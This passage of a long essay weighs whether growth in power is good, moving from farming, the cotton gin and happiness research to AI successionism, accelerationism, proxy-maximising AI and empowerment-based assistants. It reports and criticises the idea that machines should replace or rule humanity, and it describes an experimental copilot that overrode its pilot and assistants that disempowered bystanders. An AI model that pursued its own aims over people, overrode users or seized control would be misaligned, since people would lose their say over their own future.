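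In mathematics, Georg Cantor proved in the 1870s that some infinite collections are larger than others, something nobody had known and few had thought to ask about. His proof depended on centuries of earlier mathematics and a society that could pay someone to think about it, though it required no machine. So the discovery claim is true of at least some powers. It is harder to say whether the goods outweigh the evils that arrived with them.

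### Farm animals, warheads and early farmers

Vitamin D prevents rickets in children, but adding it to feed also allowed farmers to raise chickens that never saw the sun. Humans now slaughter more than 80 billion farmed land animals a year, according to Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare*. The Sentience Institute estimates that farmers keep about 31 billion land animals at any one time, 74% of them in factory farms, along with between 39 and 216 billion fish. The range for fish is wide because the data are poor, and the 74% relies heavily on a source whose method is unclear. The conditions are less uncertain. For example, farmers commonly castrate piglets and cut off their tails without anaesthetic, according to Our World in Data's *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered*.

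Nuclear weapons pose a different kind of harm, most of which has not happened. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use. The total is far below its peak of about 70,000 in the 1980s, so governments can give up a power they already have. But military stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads in the past year. Some people credit these weapons with preventing another world war. If they are right, the weapons have done good so far, but they also expose everyone to a risk that no earlier generation faced.

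Farming is the oldest example. Archaeologists have often found that early farmers were shorter than the foragers before them, with more tooth decay and more signs of infection and poor nutrition. Farmers ate a narrower range of foods and lived close together, near their animals and their waste. The pattern varies from place to place, and skeletons are imperfect evidence of health, because someone who dies quickly of an infection may have unmarked bones, while someone who survives it for years has scarred ones. Still, farming probably worsened the typical person's health in many places for a long time, while feeding many more people and eventually supporting cities, writing and medicine. Someone who cares about average welfare will judge the first few thousand years of farming differently from someone who cares about total welfare.

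### The cotton gin

A cotton gin separates cotton fibre from its seeds. The cotton that grew well inland in the American South had sticky seeds, and a worker needed several hours to clean a pound by hand. In 1793 Eli Whitney built a machine that could clean up to fifty pounds in a day. According to Prologue Magazine's *Eli Whitney's Patent for the Cotton Gin* (2004), he originally thought saving so much labour might help end slavery.

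Slavery expanded instead, because the gin saved labour in cleaning cotton but not in planting or picking it. Once cleaning was cheap, it paid to grow far more cotton, and planters wanted more people in the fields. Olmstead and Rhode (2008), in *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, calculate that cotton output rose by 6.6% a year between 1800 and 1860. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Total Slave Population by State, 1790-1860* lists census counts of 694,207 enslaved people in 1790 and 3,950,546 in 1860, nearly six times as many.

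The gin doesn't account for all of that increase in the enslaved population. Traders brought in a last large group of captives from Africa between 1793 and 1807, when cotton was becoming a major export. But after Congress ended the trade, almost all the growth came from births, as Engerman, Sutch and Wright explain in *Slavery*. The white population grew more than eightfold between the same two censuses, partly through immigration. So the enslaved population might well have grown a great deal without cotton.

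The cotton boom probably had a larger effect on where enslaved people lived and on how hard their owners fought to keep them. About 835,000 people were taken from the older states to the new cotton country between 1790 and 1860, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Evolution of Slavery*, and Engerman and colleagues report that roughly half of such moves happened through sales. Mississippi's enslaved population grew from 17,088 in 1810 to 436,631 in 1860. The market value of all enslaved people rose from $291 million in 1805 to more than $3 billion in 1860. Many owners freed slaves after the Revolution, even in the South, but by the 1850s Texas, Mississippi and Georgia had banned owners from doing so altogether.

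Historians also disagree about how much of the boom was due to Whitney. Angela Lakwete's *Inventing the Cotton Gin* (2003) argues that he did not invent the gin, since people in China, India and the Mediterranean had used gins for centuries and American mechanics were already trying out new designs. Bisno (2026), in *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South*, complains that very few historians have studied the machine seriously. Olmstead and Rhode used the records of 142 plantations to show that the cotton a person picked in a day roughly quadrupled between 1801 and 1862, and they think new varieties of cotton explain most of the increase. The Searchable Museum's *King Cotton* attributes it to higher quotas and the whip. Both explanations could be partly right, because cotton that is easier to pick lets an overseer set a higher quota, and violence makes people meet it.

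The gin was therefore one cause among several, along with better seeds, demand from British mills, and laws that allowed slavery. It would have cleaned cotton without those laws, and Southern farmers kept using gins after abolition. By the 1880s they were growing more cotton than before the Civil War. This fits the neutrality claim well. Like the dictator who tortures prisoners and builds laboratories, the gin is an awkward case for anyone who measures the good by total power, because it added to the power of planters, mill owners and everyone who could now afford a cotton shirt.

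### Does prosperity improve people's values?

A defender of power could accept all this and say that people's aims improve as they become richer and better educated. The political scientist Christian Welzel gives the most systematic evidence for this in *Freedom Rising* (2013), using the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their beliefs since 1981. Welzel combines twelve of its questions into an index of "emancipative values", covering autonomy, choice, equality and having a voice (Bates 2014). Some of the questions are about free speech and how much say people should have at work. He compares the index with people's "action resources", roughly their money, education and connections to others.

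Welzel finds that people with more of these resources tend to hold more emancipative values. He thinks the resources come first. Someone who can't read or travel gets little use out of a free press, but once people can use a freedom, they start to value it and then demand it from their governments. If he is right, as ordinary people gain power, they gradually come to want freedom for everyone.

The evidence for change over time is weaker than the evidence from comparing countries. Most of the surveys are recent, so Welzel estimated values for earlier decades, according to the documentation for *Data from Freedom Rising by Christian Welzel*. Critics used only real survey answers from countries that were less than fully free in 1995 and had at least fifteen years of data, and found that the average score had barely risen, from 0.35 to 0.36. They attribute the rising trend in Welzel's charts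 for such countries to his method of filling in missing values.

Many readers will think a higher score means better values, but a person who puts obedience and tradition first will not. The index is also about how people should treat one another, not animals. People usually eat more meat as they get richer, so a country can score higher every decade while it builds more factory farms.

The economist Benjamin Friedman makes a related argument in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), but he thinks what matters is whether incomes are rising rather than how high they are. In a talk recorded under the same title by the Carnegie Council (2005), he argues that growth encourages tolerance, democracy and generosity to the poor, and that stagnation does the reverse. People judge their standard of living partly against their own past and partly against their neighbours. When most of them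 are doing better than they used to, they worry less about a neighbour catching up. Friedman supports this by comparing periods of growth and stagnation in the histories of the United States and several European countries.

Friedman accepts exceptions to his theory, and the largest is the Great Depression, when Americans responded to economic collapse with the New Deal. Hill (2006), in a review also called *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, thinks Friedman spoiled a good economic history by claiming too much for it. Wilkinson, in another review with the same title, calls the book "magnificent and flawed" and finds its theory fragile. It is easy to find periods that fit the theory when there are only a handful of countries and many things are changing at once.

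The cotton South is a difficult case for Friedman because its economy grew quickly while its slavery laws became harsher. He could answer that growth improves values only when most people share in it. That restriction is reasonable, but it makes the effect depend on who gets the gains, and people with power have often decided that for themselves.

If a rich country stopped growing, Welzel would expect its people to keep their liberal values, because they would still have the resources that produced them, while Friedman would expect them to be in danger of losing those values.

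### Does economic growth make people happier?

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin found in surveys that richer people were happier than poorer people in the same country, but that Americans as a whole had not become steadily happier as the country grew richer. *The Easterlin Paradox* (Easterlin and O'Connor, 2025) states more generally that higher incomes go with greater happiness at any one time, but that happiness does not rise with income over the long run.

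The usual explanation is that people compare themselves with others. A woman whose pay doubles can buy a bigger house, but if everyone's pay doubles, her friends can buy bigger houses too. People also get used to what they have. O'Connor mentions other possible causes, such as pollution and declining trust, which may cancel out some of the benefits of growth.

In 2008 the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers argued that happiness rises with income over time, and that Easterlin had failed to detect the link. Part of the dispute is about measurement. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so a short data series can show happiness and income moving together even if neither has a lasting effect on the other. O'Connor therefore compares long-run trends, and thinks that a series should cover at least ten years and preferably a full business cycle. Easterlin and O'Connor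 also treat 13 countries separately because their data begin after the collapse of communism, when happiness may have been recovering from the collapse.

Nigeria's income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, but average life satisfaction fell. India's economy also grew quickly, but its people became no happier. Happiness rose with income in South Africa and Russia, but South Africa had ended apartheid and Russia had ended communism, so it is hard to say how much growth contributed.

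O'Connor, summarising results from up to 123 countries, says that even on the largest estimate, an extra percentage point of growth every year would take about a century to raise average happiness by one point. A century of such growth would make a country only about 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been, and one point on a scale of about ten is quite a lot to gain from that. On this estimate, growth could still matter, though the other estimates are smaller.

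The disagreement is sharpest about poor countries. The Economics Observatory describes a study that found no significant link between growth and happiness in high-income countries from 2009 to 2019. In poorer countries, higher income went with greater happiness even after the researchers allowed for social conditions. O'Connor replies that the long-run relationship in 71 less-developed countries was even weaker than in developed ones. Money probably helps people who can't afford food, but when average national income rises, the extra money may reach them slowly or not at all.

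Happiness can change permanently, and O'Connor reports that it has risen over long periods in most countries. Easterlin thought it rose because of full employment and a safety net. Other researchers have found that happiness is more likely to rise alongside economic growth where inequality is not increasing and people trust each other. The Happier Lives Institute's *Will faster economic growth make us happier?* uses Easterlin's findings against the economist Tyler Cowen, who argues that we should mainly try to raise the long-run growth rate. If Easterlin is right, how a country uses its wealth matters more than how fast that wealth grows, as someone who thinks power is only a means would expect.

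### Whose lives are in the record

Adding up the gains and harms requires a decision about who counts. There are nearly four farmed land animals for every human being. If, to use invented numbers, modern life is worth 10 units more to each of 8 billion people, and each of 31 billion farmed animals has a life worth −2, the balance is +18 billion. If each animal's life is worth −3, the balance is −13 billion. Further research on child mortality will not settle which balance is right, because nobody knows how to measure human and animal lives on one scale, and some people think that animals should not count at all.

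The people who suffered most from other people's power also left the fewest records. Planters kept account books, while most of the people they enslaved were prevented from learning to write. Happiness surveys, on the other hand, can miss gains. If a child who would once have died survives and later reports average happiness, the average does not change, although her life is surely one of the largest gains there has been.

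Catastrophes that would have killed everyone can't appear in the record either. If the Cuban missile crisis had ended in a full nuclear war, there might be nobody to write a hopeful history of the twentieth century. People have survived eighty years of nuclear weapons, which is some evidence that they can manage dangerous powers. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because anyone able to consider the question must have survived.

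Many of the gains came when rulers needed healthy and educated people. During the Boer War, the British army turned away large numbers of unfit recruits, and the resulting alarm helped bring in school meals in 1906. Factory owners wanted workers who could read instructions. Workers could also demand better treatment, because a strike hurt their employers. Where the powerful needed only manual labor, they gave people much less. Planters needed enslaved people to stay alive and have children, but denied them education.

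A ruler whose machines did the work and the fighting would need people even less. The closest recent parallel may be a state funded by oil. Equatorial Guinea's ruling family became extremely rich while most of the population stayed poor. Norway used its oil money for the whole country, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil.

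## Proposals that AI should expand power or intelligence for its own sake

Successionism is a recent name for the view that it would be acceptable for machines to stop needing human beings, as long as the machines were good enough. It can mean that AI should make the large decisions about the future that people make now, or that AI could rightly be the only thing left alive. Someone could hold the first view without the second, wanting machines to govern while people go on living and having children.

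Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk did not want digital minds to take over, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Musk has since sounded more like Page. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes an October 2026 post in which Musk calls spreading superintelligence to the stars a great success for a "biological bootloader". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software.) Many readers took him to mean that machines should replace us.

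Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term "AI successionism" obscures another group, who reject AI as a successor but want transformed humans to take over from our species. The two groups need different arguments, because Bostrom's case for posthuman lives is about what would be good for a person who chose to change, whereas an AI successor might not include anyone alive today.

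### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs the market research firm Emerj, is one of the most active advocates of an AI successor. He hosts a podcast and organises meetings on the subject. Vox reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came to one of these meetings in New York in September 2025.

He takes the word *potentia* from Spinoza and uses it to mean, roughly, all the powers that let living things survive and act, such as shells, eyesight and language. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, was unsure what the term meant and guessed that it was something like "the spark of life".

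In *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, Faggella told Koetsier that humans experience far more richness than the "wiggling amino acid" they came from, and that there is presumably as much richness again above us. An animal without language can't enjoy a joke, and for most of the Earth's history no creature could. As in Bostrom's argument for posthuman lives, it would be surprising if the new goods stopped with us. A mind that could redesign itself might go much further. It might also live where we can't, and *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, by Sutner, quotes Faggella's hope that it would populate galaxies. At the New York meeting, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, and suggested that if something else could carry the flame further, we should let it.

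Faggella also thinks humanity will probably fade out fairly soon after people build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do what human minds do), and that we won't have much control over this. If he is right, objecting that we would rather stay won't help, and the only open question is whether something valuable comes after us.

WIRED reported in June 2025 that Daniel Faggella wants a successor so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it decide the future of life. He said it must be conscious and must also have autopoiesis, by which he means the ability to keep evolving and generating new kinds of experience.

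Faggella wants intelligence to rise beyond us, but he does not want to hurry. He compares people's opinions on a grid. One axis is the destination: keeping humanity as it is, using AI and enhancement with human beings still at the centre, or letting intelligence rise beyond us. The other axis is how to get there, whether by strict control, international cooperation or no regulation at all. Faggella favours the third destination, reached through cooperation, but would be happy to stop at the second for a while. He puts the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at the second, as someone open to going further eventually.

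Faggella suspects that everything before us has had to fade out, but the history of life doesn't fully support this. Most species have died out, but the older kinds of life have not. Fish did not disappear when some of their descendants walked onto land, and bacteria still vastly outnumber everything else. So richer forms of life can arise without replacing simpler ones. An argument that treats us as the next amino acid also leaves out that human beings have a great deal to lose, while amino acids had no experiences and so had nothing to lose.

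### Is this the identity claim or the discovery claim?

Faggella's own words support both readings. Sutner quotes him defining a worthy successor as having more capability, intelligence, and "ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value" than all of humanity. "Subsequently" suggests that value simply follows from capability, which is close to the identity claim.

But he told Koetsier that a worthy successor will not come automatically, and that developers should not take the first thing that "smells like strong AI" and run it on as many chips as they can. Someone who accepted the identity claim could give the same advice, because a badly made AI might destroy us and then stagnate, leaving less power in the world than a slower start would have.

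The requirement of consciousness is much harder to fit with the identity claim. Imagine a machine that has no experiences but keeps gaining abilities forever as it spreads through the galaxy. If the growth of power is the growth of good, this machine is the best thing ever to happen. Faggella, who wants to keep the flame alight, ought to call it a disaster. So he seems to be making the discovery claim and assuming that the new goods will outweigh the new evils. He has no more evidence for that assumption than Bostrom's sage on the ridge had for the riches of the plain.

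One of Faggella's remarks makes this reading less certain. He told Koetsier that the best people can hope for is that a great intelligence will upload us into a sugar cube of computing material, where we could enjoy a trillion years of bliss in perhaps six hours of ordinary time. He calls this charity, and expects it to last until the intelligence does "something actually productive with that compute". If rich experience is what matters, it is hard to see what could be more productive than a trillion years of bliss. Faggella could reply that the machine's own experiences would be better still. Otherwise, "productive" must mean increasing power, which is the identity claim again.

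He also points out that we don't let goldfinches help write criminal law, and says we might be equally useless to a planet-sized mind. That may be a reason not to put us in charge, but it isn't a reason for us to fade out, just as toddlers' inability to help govern isn't a reason for them to fade out.

### Effective accelerationism and the laws of physics

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022 and whose members want technology to advance as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, long posted under the name Based Beff Jezos. Vox reports that the investor Marc Andreessen has listed its thinkers among his "patron saints".

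Verdon and a pseudonymous co-author argue in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) that matter tends to arrange itself to capture useful energy and turn it into heat. Living things do this well, intelligent ones do it better, and markets and companies help them do it on a larger scale. The two conclude that the universe tends to produce bigger and smarter civilisations, and that we should further this tendency. They do not care whether the intelligence is biological.

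The physics behind this is real. For a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T,

P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(Q / kT).

P(forward) is the probability that the system follows a particular path, P(reverse) is the probability that it follows the same path backwards, Q is the heat it releases along the way, and k is a constant. A process that releases 10kT of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its exact reversal, which is why nobody sees ash turn back into wood. The physicist Jeremy England used results of this kind to suggest that atoms driven by an outside source of energy will often settle into arrangements that absorb that energy well, which might help explain how life began.

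However, the equation compares a process only with its own reversal, not with other possible outcomes, so we can't use it to work out whether a civilisation is more likely than a desert. Intelligence also isn't especially good at releasing heat. A forest fire releases in an afternoon energy that the trees took decades to store, and most of us would still want it put out.

Even if physics favours intelligent civilisations, it does not follow that they are good. Tumours are also very effective at capturing energy and growing, and that is no reason to leave them untreated. Verdon tends to speak of faith at this point. In the Vox article he calls e/acc a "meta-religion", so he is at least honest about the gap between what the universe does and what we should want.

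Accelerationists could better defend growth by appealing to its consequences than to thermodynamics. Economic growth has helped to save children's lives and teach people to read, so they could argue that faster growth will probably do more of the same. Someone who thinks power is only a means could agree. But this argument would give us a reason to slow down wherever growth stopped helping anyone, whereas the appeal to thermodynamics was supposed to make it unnecessary to check whether growth helps. Accelerationists could also warn that societies which don't grow will lose to those that do. This is close to Land's prediction about intelligence, and neither claim establishes whether the winners deserve to win.

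### Turning one measure up to the maximum

Accelerationists often measure progress by the energy a civilisation uses. The astronomer Carl Sagan put this on a scale,

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10,

where P is the power used in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which gives a K of 0.73, and each tenfold increase adds 0.1. Energy use has gone along with many good things in the past. Now suppose an AI tries to make K as large as possible. It could surround the Sun with electric heaters. A solar system of heaters has the same K as one full of cities and concert halls that use the same amount of energy, and the heaters are much easier to build.

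Critics of successionism argue that maximising any scientific-sounding measure of value would produce something worthless. For instance, people often say they value complexity, because brains, societies and symphonies are all complex. The standard mathematical definition, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of the thing. A million zeros have very low complexity, since "print zero a million times" is a short program. A novel has more, but its patterns of spelling and grammar still let a computer compress it considerably. A string of random letters can't be compressed at all, so it is more complex than any novel of the same length, and an AI that maximised complexity would fill the universe with noise.

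Entropy is no better. It counts, in effect, how many arrangements of the atoms would look the same from outside, and it is highest when everything has spread out into a thin, even gas. Negentropy, the amount by which a thing's entropy falls short of the maximum, has the same problem, because it is greatest for a perfect crystal at absolute zero, where nothing moves.

A more careful proposal might value something between the crystal and the noise. The computer scientist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth, which is roughly how long the shortest program that produces an object takes to run. Zeros and random letters are both shallow because a program can print them quickly. The result of billions of years of evolution is deep. This is a cleverer idea, but a computer that spent a trillion years on a pointless calculation would also produce something very deep.

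These measures were only ever signs of what people cared about. In the world as we know it, complexity goes with things people value, such as brains and symphonies, but a strong optimiser will look for cases where it doesn't. Choosing an undefined word, such as "intelligence" or "potentia", only makes the bad result harder to see in advance. No one can calculate what the maximum would look like, yet whoever builds the AI will still have to turn the word into something it can pursue.

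*Conatus as Viability* (Yamaki and Churiki, 2026) gives a mathematical form to Spinoza's idea of power. It treats *potentia* as a "viability function", which tracks how well a system can persist, and striving as the condition that this function's expected change is not negative. The paper offers this as an interpretation of Spinoza and does not propose it as a goal for AI. If the goal were to maximize persistence, the ideal might be a system that is extremely hard to destroy but does very little.

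Critics also tell a story in which a salesman offers to replace a forest with plastic plants that are greener than any leaf and drones that sing louder than any bird. A walker says she also likes the smell, the insects and the way everything keeps growing, and the salesman promises to add more of each. She can't list everything she likes, and whatever she leaves out will disappear. Listing everything that is good about love would be even harder.

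But the salesman's mistake might only be that he has thought of a bad forest. Loggers have cut down nearly all the old redwoods in California, and a fungus has killed most of the American chestnuts. Someone who brought these trees back, got rid of the ticks and made the trees easier to climb would surely have improved the forest. So the story leaves open that something could be better than what we have, but it does show that we shouldn't trust a short description of what would be better, and that we should want to walk around the new forest before anyone cuts down the old one.

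### A process instead of a quantity

Some readers sympathetic to Faggella think this misses the point. They read *potentia* as a process in which life keeps producing new forms, not as a quantity. For them, the important question is what kind of process should shape the future. It could be centralised or spread out, and guided by curiosity or by dogma. Humans might keep a large role in it.

Pumo suggests something similar in *A Framework for Agency Utilitarianism*, which its editor calls extremely speculative. Pumo compares value to an endless game that the players are winning for as long as it goes on.

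Some experimental evidence supports preferring exploration to a fixed target. In 2011 the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved simulated robots to get through a maze full of dead ends. When they selected the robots that got closest to the exit, only 3 of 40 runs succeeded, because robots kept getting stuck in dead ends near it. When they ignored the exit and selected robots that ended up somewhere new, 39 of 40 runs succeeded.

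But Lehman and Stanley knew where the exit was, and could tell when a robot had found it. Their search for novelty also depended on the maze's walls. The future is more like the version of the maze that they opened so that robots could wander into empty space. In that version, the search rarely found the exit, because the robots could always go somewhere new and useless.

An open-ended process can also be horrible. Viruses keep evolving new ways to infect us, and an arms race may never reach a final state. To rule these out, a defender has to say that the process should respect individuals, or let people question it, or produce more joy than misery. These requirements are sensible, and the people who favour this reading mostly accept them, but they are familiar human values that don't come from the process itself. The reply therefore avoids the gas cloud and the crystal, but it no longer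 values the growth of power for its own sake.

### What a capable successor might lack

In *Should the Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander considers what he would want to know about AIs before he was happy to leave them the universe, including whether they would be conscious. They probably would be if experience comes with any sufficiently advanced information processing, but if it depends on some particular feature of animal brains, a civilisation of brilliant machines might contain no conscious beings. There is no agreed test for consciousness, and a machine that has learned from human writing will talk about its feelings whether or not it has any.

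He also asks whether they would be individuals. Each human body has one mind, whereas an AI can run as a million copies or merge with other systems. Friendship, privacy and disagreement all seem to need separate people, so a single vast mind could be very capable and still have none of them.

A machine that only wanted paperclips would study physics because physics would help it make them, but it would have no such reason to write music. The minds Bostrom describes, which copy themselves and work all day, might have no use for music either.

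A successor could lack all three and still be more capable than us by any measure in this debate. Alexander thinks something would be wrong with its replacing us even if it had them. He argues that if cultured and conscious aliens were on their way to kill us and take the Earth, we would be right to fight them, because admitting that their lives are worth living does not oblige us to die for them.

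A researcher from a large AI company gave Vox's reporter a different reason for being relaxed about the end of humanity. AIs have learned from human text, he said, so something of the human spirit would survive in them. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on machine learning, compares AIs to children. In remarks that Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* repeats, he asks whether a parent would want a button that could turn a child off, and says there is nothing sacred about human DNA.

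He is right about DNA, but few parents love their children for it. The comparison with children also implies something he may not want, that we should build AI slowly and expect it to leave the older generation alone. Parents know roughly what a baby is like inside because they were babies once, and they spend years teaching children not to hurt people. Grown children live alongside their parents, and the law stops them if they try to get rid of anyone.

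### Would greater beings matter more?

In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, examines how an AI successor might matter more morally than we do. If a human life matters more than a mouse's because human pleasures and pains are richer, a machine with vastly greater pleasures might matter more than a human being. If moral standing depends instead on the ability to reason about duty, a machine might reason far better. If it depends on the capacity to flourish through things like friendship, a machine might be able to flourish in more ways.

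The first view has alarming consequences. If moral weight is proportional to the capacity for pleasure, a single machine with ten billion times the capacity of an ordinary person would outweigh everyone now alive, and we would have to give it whatever it enjoyed.

Most people reject this kind of reasoning about human beings. Hospitals don't give priority to patients who enjoy life more intensely or think more clearly. John Rawls explained how equality could be compatible with such differences by using the example of points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some are nearer the centre. If moral standing works like this, anyone who has enough of the relevant capacity has full standing, and having more of that capacity doesn't increase it.

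A defender of superhuman standing can say that the differences among people are too small to matter, but that the difference between people and a great machine would be large enough. The defender then has to say how large a difference must be to matter. The circle also does not explain very well why mice should count for less than people rather than not at all.

Equal standing would not fully protect us either. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* points out that if sentience is central to moral standing, AI systems might outweigh us in total. Someone could copy a conscious program ten billion times, and if each copy counted as much as a person, humans would be a minority. Faggella says that his friend Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, avoids such results by holding that posthuman experience doesn't count at all. That seems too strong, since a machine in agony would surely matter.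 More plausibly, the interests of conscious machines would count once they existed, but this would give us no duty to create them, and we could decide not to make ten billion copies.

### An AI that aims at the good

If power is only a means, a designer might do better to give the AI the end itself as its goal. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discussed telling an AI to do whatever is morally right and letting it find out what that is, instead of giving it a list of values. An AI that reasons much better than we do might correct mistakes we don't know we are making. It would have no reason to fill the universe with heaters or noise, because it would understand that these were worthless, and it would seek power only as far as power was useful.

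This requires the AI to care about what is right as well as understand it, and the orthogonality thesis implies that understanding doesn't guarantee caring. Moral philosophers also disagree about whether there are any moral facts. If there are, they may be unwelcome. For example, if we ought to produce as much pleasure as possible, the AI might take us apart to make something that produces pleasure more efficiently. Bostrom therefore considers a milder instruction, which is to do what people would want as long as it is morally permissible.

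Teslo (2026) writes in *Handing over humanity* that many people in San Francisco regard benevolent rule by machines as one of the better outcomes. She quotes a developer who preferred it to his greatest fear, that everybody would die. But she objects that it leaves people very little room to direct their own lives. An AI that really aimed at the good could take account of this and might leave many decisions to us, because making them is part of living well, but we would keep that freedom only as long as the AI thought we should.

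Carlsmith prefers a successor that is a wiser civilisation rather than a single entity, according to the summary of Faggella's podcast interview with him, *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*. In this civilisation, people use AI as a set of tools to think more clearly and do better philosophy. The AI can suggest that we are wrong about something, and we can ask for its reasons.

Limiting AI to giving advice loses some of the benefit of having a better mind in charge. In the American South in 1850, an excellent moral adviser would have told the planters to free the people they enslaved, and they would have ignored it. An AI with control could have ended slavery immediately. But the planters would also have had a say in what that AI was told to value, and people with mistaken values are as poorly suited to designing a ruler as to ruling. People who are still debating their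 values can at least change their minds.

### What a designer would have to specify

An engineer would face very different tasks in building a successor, an accelerating economy or a moral machine.

| Aim of the AI | What the designer must specify | How a mistake would show |
|---|---|---|
| More energy use or growth | A quantity, such as watts | The figures keep improving while people's lives get worse |
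| More *potentia* | Which powers count, how to weigh them, and a test for consciousness | Possibly not at all, if the successor talks like a conscious being |
| An open-ended process | Which kinds of novelty to allow, and who can stop it | Endless variety that nobody is glad of |
| The good itself | How to make the AI care about moral truth, and what to do if there is none | The AI announces a surprising moral discovery |
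| Tools for a wiser civilisation | What the tools may do, and whose questions they answer | People make bad decisions, or stop checking the advice |

Energy is the easiest aim to specify and test. Before anyone builds the system, a designer can ask which world would score highest, see that it is full of heaters, and reconsider the aim. Nobody can do the same with *potentia* until someone defines it. Faggella's requirement of consciousness is the best part of his proposal, but also the hardest for engineers to check. If they got it wrong, there might be no people left to recognize the mistake.

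An AI's mistakes about the good could be hard to tell from discoveries. Suppose an AI concludes that human beings should have fewer children so that conscious machines can have more room. It might have discovered something that we are too selfish to see, or its training might have gone slightly wrong, and it could behave the same way in either case. We would have to examine its reasons, which may be too long or too strange for us to follow. An AI that had to persuade people before acting would be less likely to act on such a mistake, though a very persuasive one might talk them into it.

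## Proposals that AI should increase the power of human beings

Designers could also leave judgements about the good to people and build an AI that expands what people can do. A librarian who doesn't know what visitors want to read can still help them by opening earlier, repairing the catalogue and buying more books. Under these proposals, an AI succeeds only if human beings can do more, whereas Faggella's *potentia* could keep growing in machines after all humans had died.

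These proposals are attractive because the AI wouldn't have to know what anyone wants. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, argue that people's preferences change, that their behaviour doesn't settle what they prefer, and that any prediction of their preferences will be uncertain. An AI that acted on a mistaken guess could do a lot of damage, but one that only expanded people's options would leave them free to choose. People can support this without believing that the growth of power is the growth of good, since they may think that power is only a means but that human beings will use it better than a machine would.

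### Measuring control in bits

In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of control that they called empowerment. They observed that a bacterium surrounded by sugar, a high-ranking chimpanzee and a person with money all have more possibilities open to them, in a passage that Jacob Cannell quotes in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). An agent's empowerment is

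E = max I(A; S′), taking the maximum over every way of choosing actions.

A is the agent's action, or series of actions, and S′ is the state of the world that results. I is the mutual information between them, which is how much an observer would learn about the result, in bits, from hearing what the agent did. In full,

I(A; S′) = Σ p(a) P(s′|a) log₂ [P(s′|a) / P(s′)], taking the sum over every action a and every state s′.

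Here p(a) is how often the agent chooses a, P(s′|a) is the chance that a leads to s′, and P(s′) is the overall chance of s′. Because of the maximum, abilities count even if the agent never uses them. (Klyubin and his colleagues originally measured the effect on the agent's own senses. By that standard a mirror gives its owner a great deal of power, so later researchers have often measured the effect on the world instead.)

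If each of a woman's actions has one certain result, her empowerment in bits is log₂ of the number of different states she can reach. With 16 reachable states, she has 4 bits. If an AI opens a door to 16 more, her empowerment rises to 5 bits, even if she would be in agony in every new state. A door to 15 delightful states would raise it only to log₂ 31, or about 4.95 bits, so an AI that maximised her empowerment would open the door to the 16 agonising states instead.

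A defender can say that she doesn't have to go through the door, and that it probably does her no harm if she knows what is behind it. But the AI chose a door that nobody would want over one that she would have used every day.

Control also has to be reliable. If a lift has 16 buttons but takes her to a random floor whichever one she presses, the buttons give her no empowerment. If there are only two floors and each button sends her to the wrong one a tenth of the time, she has about 0.53 bits of empowerment instead of the 1 bit that reliable buttons would give her.

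### Assistants that don't know what the user wants

Researchers have tried using measures like this to train assistants. Cannell describes an experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant tried to keep as many states as possible within a leader's reach, without knowing the leader's goal. In a simple grid world, the assistant learned to open a door for the leader. It also learned to move aside to let the leader go down a tunnel to a reward, but only when it planned far enough ahead. Otherwise it blocked the tunnel, because someone in a tunnel has few places to go next. In a game of tag, assistants that protected the leader's choices did better than assistants with direct supervised training.

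Yuqing Du and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2020 on a computer game in which players try to land a spacecraft on the Moon. Their automatic copilot combined the game's ordinary reward with a term for the pilot's empowerment. With a moderate weight on empowerment, the copilot steadied the craft and helped people land. A commenter on Cannell's essay points out that with too much weight, it overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air can go to far more places than one on the ground.

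Cannell replies that the game ends too soon. If the fuel could run out and the pilot had years of work to do on the Moon, landing safely would be the empowering choice. He is right about that case, but a longer horizon helps only when what a person wants leads to further options. It would not help a pilot who is landing at the end of her last flight and just wants to be home.

### Helping one person at another's expense

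These experiments had either a single person to help or opponents to defeat. Most assistants will also work around bystanders. For example, a manager's scheduling assistant might keep reserving all the good meeting rooms, leaving none for colleagues. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied the effect on bystanders in a five-by-five grid containing walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. They trained some assistants to raise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Then they checked whether the bystander's actions had less influence on what happened next than they would have had with an assistant that acted at random.

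The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost power, out of 100 random layouts for each row.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
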